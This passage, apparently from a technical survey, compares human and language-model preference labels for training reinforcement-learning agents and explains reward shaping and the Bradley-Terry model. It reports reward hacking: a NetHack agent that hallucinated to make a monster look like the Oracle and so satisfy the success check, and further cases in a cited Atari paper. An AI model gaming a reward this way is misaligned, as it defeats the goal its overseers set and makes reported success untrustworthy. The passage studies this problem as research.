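or 4 percentage points. With 400 pairs the error falls to 2 points, and at four seconds each the work takes less than half an hour. A random sample may still miss a small group of states that the model always misranks, so it makes sense to check some pairs near places where the agent gets stuck.

### Whether a model's labels are good enough

Human labels are an imperfect standard of comparison. Christiano and colleagues compared them with labels computed from each task's own reward, which contain no mistakes. On the robot tasks, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as computed labels. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as 40% fewer computed labels. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Each task had only one run with human labels, so these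 comparisons are rough.

To allow for careless answers, they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If the reward model gives a clip a probability P of winning, training uses

0.9P + 0.05

This correction caps the loss from one label at −log 0.05, or about 3.0, so a wrong label distorts the scores less. Without it, a single wrong label on an obvious pair can produce an arbitrarily large loss. The correction could also help with a language model's occasional errors, but not with a mistake it makes every time.

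In two tasks, human annotators in effect shaped the reward, and their labels worked better than the official reward. For a four-legged robot, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and the agent learned much better from these labels than from computed ones. In the driving game Enduro, people favoured clips in which the car made progress towards passing others, and the agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score.

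#### Control tasks with a model's labels

Motif shows that a language model's labels can also guide an agent better than a game's own score. Agents trained only on the reward from Llama 2's labels reached a higher NetHack score than agents trained directly on the score. They also survived longer and killed more monsters. Later work extended the approach to images (RL-VLM-F) and traffic. In the traffic study, training on the learned reward gave better results than training on either traffic flow or emissions alone.

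None of these studies collected human labels for the same pairs, so they can't show whether people would have been better annotators. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) comes closer. At each step of a simulated character's decision-making, a language model proposed and ranked three options, and a person chose one. Random choices would match the model's top-ranked option a third of the time. The person chose that option about 50% of the time when the character was reflecting on its experiences, but only 29.3% of the time when it was rating how important something was. Agreement was also much lower for acting, planning and talking than for reflecting.

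This is a reason not to assume that models and people agree about behaviour. It doesn't show whether they agree on robot or grid-world tasks, which often have a clear measure of progress. The model was also ranking its own proposals, which may be harder than comparing two very different states.

#### Agreement on text

Much more evidence comes from text. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a large version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with human labels on 78% of pairs of summaries. Earlier research estimated that two people agree on 73% to 77% of such pairs, so the model seems to agree with people about as often as they agree with one another. But Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs where the human annotator had a strong preference, which are probably easier to judge.

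A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that every pair has one right answer, that annotators err independently, and that each person is right with probability a. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree 75% of the time,

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.75

which gives a value for a of about 0.85. A model that agrees with such a person 78% of the time must be right about 90% of the time, because some of the disagreements are the person's mistakes. But if people are always right when they have a strong preference, the model is right only 78% of the time. The published figures are consistent with anything in between.

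Newer studies report similar or higher agreement. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with one another almost 80% of the time and with language models about 80% to 90% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which covers conversations about dementia care, labels computed from a language model's scores matched the majority of three people on 81.3% of 400 pairs.

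One way to get better labels is to keep only those on which several model answers agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compared corrections of ungrammatical sentences and checked 100 pairs against human judgement. Where people reached a consensus, unanimous model labels matched it 77.4% of the time (about 24 of 31 pairs) and split labels matched it 57.9% of the time (about 11 of 19). With so few pairs, the gap could be due to chance.

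In the same study, when one of the two corrections was a rewrite of the sentence, people preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time and the models preferred it 66.7% of the time. The number of pairs was again very small, but if people and models do differ in taste, collecting more labels from the same models won't remove the difference.

#### What happens after training

Agreement between model and human labels matters less than how well the trained system performs. Lee and colleagues trained language models on summarising and dialogue, using either human labels or labels from PaLM 2. People had no clear preference for summaries or helpful dialogue, choosing the system trained on PaLM 2 labels 50% and 52% of the time. For harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of answers harmless when the system was trained on PaLM 2 labels, compared with 76% when it was trained on human labels.

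This happened even though the reward models trained on human labels predicted human preferences between summaries more accurately (79.3% compared with 74.2%). A reward model's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to its usefulness in training. Both kinds of labels also led the systems to write longer summaries, which readers may favour for their length. The two systems beat the baseline, a model fine-tuned on example summaries without reinforcement learning, 71% and 73% of the time, but these figures fell to 59% and 61% after a correction for length.

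Lee and colleagues found that a single answer from the model, generated without randomness, agreed with people 78.0% of the time. When they sampled 16 explanations with some randomness and averaged the resulting answers, agreement fell, to 72.8% at the highest randomness setting. They suggest that randomness made the explanations worse. Lin and colleagues got better results by asking Mixtral five times, so the benefit of repetition seems to depend on the model, the task and the amount of randomness.

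The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias. It advises starting with a model's labels and expecting to add human ones in larger projects. This fits the results above, since more labels average out noise but not bias. A 2026 statistical survey with the same title mentions work on combining many biased model labels with a few good human ones. Lee and colleagues tried a simple mixture of the two and found no improvement over human labels alone.

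### Whose preferences the labels carry

A language model's labels also reflect human preferences, but these preferences come from people who may know nothing about the task. The version of Llama 2 used for Motif was trained on human writing and human annotators' preferences. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained with its labels were less likely to kill their pets in the game, although nobody had asked for this behavior.

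Changing one sentence of a prompt can also change an agent's behavior, and it is much less work than asking people to label thousands of pairs again. Adding a preference for collecting gold led agents to collect 106% more of it, and adding a preference for combat led to 150% more kills. In the traffic study, an instruction to prioritize north–south traffic raised its share of the flow from about half to 58%. An instruction to keep this traffic moving because of possible emergency vehicles raised it to 77%.

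But the effect of a prompt's wording can be hard to predict. One NetHack task gives the agent a reward for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. When Klissarov and colleagues combined this reward with the one from Llama 2's labels, the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mould and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations, and then wait until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The game counted this as success. With a differently worded prompt that meant nearly the same, the agent learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the Oracle.

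Agents trained only on the task reward did not discover this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem *misalignment by composition*, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to unwanted behaviour when added together. The agent had learned from the model's labels to survive for thousands of turns, and it used that skill to exploit a flaw in the task reward.

Lee and colleagues warn that training on a model's labels can pass on and amplify the model's biases. For fields such as medicine and law, they recommend labels from trained human experts.

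Human labels don't represent everybody's preferences either. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and labelled new behaviours such as backflips themselves. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people agreed with one another on 94.4% of comparisons for ordinary prompts but only 40.0% for prompts adapted to a particular user. On the adapted prompts, models agreed with people 50.0% of the time and with one another every time, although the researchers had selected these examples for high consensus. The human figures have very wide margins of error, but they still suggest that a language model's consistent answers can hide real disagreement between people when preferences are personal.

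### Defining a goal or speeding up learning

Researchers have mostly used human labels to define what the agent should do, and an exact shaping term can't do that. The comparison so far has left out this difference between human and model labels.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes human feedback as evidence about a goal that people have but can't write down. For example, nobody has a formula for a funny answer, but people can recognise one. The reward model estimates that goal.

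Christiano and colleagues used human labels in this way to teach the hopping robot to do backflips. They had no formula for a good backflip, but 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, were enough. Episodes in these robot tasks normally end when the robot falls, which gives the agent a hint about the goal. The researchers stopped falls from ending episodes, so the agent had to learn the goal from the labels alone.

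*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations to the human comparisons. The trained agents outperformed humans on two of nine games without receiving the game's reward. The paper also reports cases of reward hacking, so a goal learned from people is not necessarily safe.

#### Why exact shaping cannot add a preference

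*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik et al., 2026) used 350 human comparisons to improve how a simulated robot drives to a goal. The annotators also recorded reasons for their choices, such as keeping a safe distance from obstacles. The researchers added the reward learned from this feedback to the task reward at each step. The success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%, and the robot kept further from obstacles in the paper's sample routes.

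This reward can change which route is best. In a simplified example, a robot gets 1 for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.99. A direct route takes 10 steps and passes close to a person, while a wider route takes 12 steps. People prefer the wider route, so the learned reward is −0.05 on each step near the person (steps 4, 5 and 6).

| Reward | Direct route | Wider route |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.914 | 0.895 |
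| Task reward plus the human reward | 0.769 | 0.895 |
| Task reward plus exact shaping from the same labels | 0.914 − Φ(s₀) | 0.895 − Φ(s₀) |

If the agent receives the human reward directly, the wider route is better. With exact shaping, the direct route stays ahead by the same margin as before, however strongly people prefer the wider one. Exact shaping keeps labels from changing the goal, which protects against bad labels but also prevents good ones from improving the goal.

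Exact shaping can't repair a wrong task reward either. If Klissarov and colleagues had turned Llama 2's labels into an exact shaping term, the game would still have counted a hallucinated Oracle as success. The agent might have been less likely to discover the trick, but the trick would have earned the same task reward. To fix this, the researchers also tested a task reward that counted success only when the agent wasn't hallucinating. Motif still did well, though it succeeded less often.

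#### The reply from score differences

Lin and colleagues could reply that their agents do learn a goal from labels, because the plain score difference can define one. But this approach loses the invariance guarantee and replaces human judgement with the language model's.

Their experiments are a weaker test of this ability than Christiano and colleagues' were, because the step penalty in the grid worlds is already a simple task reward.

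Score differences also work poorly as a reward for some goals. A robot doing repeated backflips keeps returning to the same posture, so the gains and losses in its score nearly cancel over each flip. In an endless task, flipping could still be the best policy, but at γ = 0.99 its advantage over standing still would be only 1% as large as with the direct reward.

### The annotator and the reward are separate choices

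Mathematically, human labels and a language model's labels can each be used for either direct rewards or potentials. The Bradley–Terry formula applies to labels from any annotator, and the designer can use the resulting score in any of the three forms.

| Annotator | Direct reward | Score difference | Exact shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Christiano and colleagues; Nayak and colleagues, added to a task reward | | |
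| Language or vision-language model | Klissarov and colleagues; the traffic study; RL-VLM-F | Lin and colleagues | VLM-PBRS |
| Written rule | Computed labels in Christiano and colleagues | "Human" rankings in Lin and colleagues | Deliberately wrong labels in the VLM-PBRS tests |

In the multi-agent study, Lin and colleagues call the rankings from their written rule "human", but no annotators compared the states. So although GPT-4o's labels did slightly better in one task, this doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better annotator than a person.

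Comparing Christiano and colleagues' results with those of VLM-PBRS cannot separate the effect of the annotator from that of the reward form, because the studies differ in both, as well as in their tasks and learning algorithms. To isolate the annotator's effect, researchers would have to collect human and model labels for the same pairs and use both sets in the same reward form. They would have to keep the labels the same and change how the score enters the reward to isolate the effect of the form.

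#### Using human labels as a potential

People would probably find single states harder to label than clips. Christiano and colleagues found that annotators needed some time just to understand a very short clip, and that each comparison of clips gave the reward model much more information than a comparison of single frames.

A designer could still fit a potential to comparisons of clips. The score differences in a clip add up to its final score minus its first. If clip 1 runs from state b₁ to state e₁, and clip 2 from b₂ to e₂, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

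P(clip 1 over clip 2) = sigmoid([σ(e₁) − σ(b₁)] − [σ(e₂) − σ(b₂)])

The annotators would have to judge progress and ignore general quality. A clip of a robot getting up from the floor shows a lot of progress, while a clip of a robot that is already walking well may show none. An annotator who prefers good walking would choose the second clip, and the fitted scores would be wrong.

Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, label clips by progress, so nobody has to compare them by hand. Their program compares a robot's camera images with a few expert demonstrations and measures how many stages of a demonstration the robot has completed in order. It labels the clip in which this measure rises more as preferred, and discards pairs in which the increases are too close. The researchers then adjust the robot's policy directly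 to fit the labels, without learning a reward. Experts still supply the goal through their demonstrations.

Because the choices are separate, a designer can also combine annotators. People could label a few hundred clips to train a reward model that defines the goal, and a language model could label thousands of states for an exact shaping term. If the reward model stays fixed, the invariance theorem applies, so the language model's mistakes could slow learning but could not change which policies are best under that reward. Shaping would not correct mistakes in the reward model itself, so people's time would be best used on the labels that define the goal.
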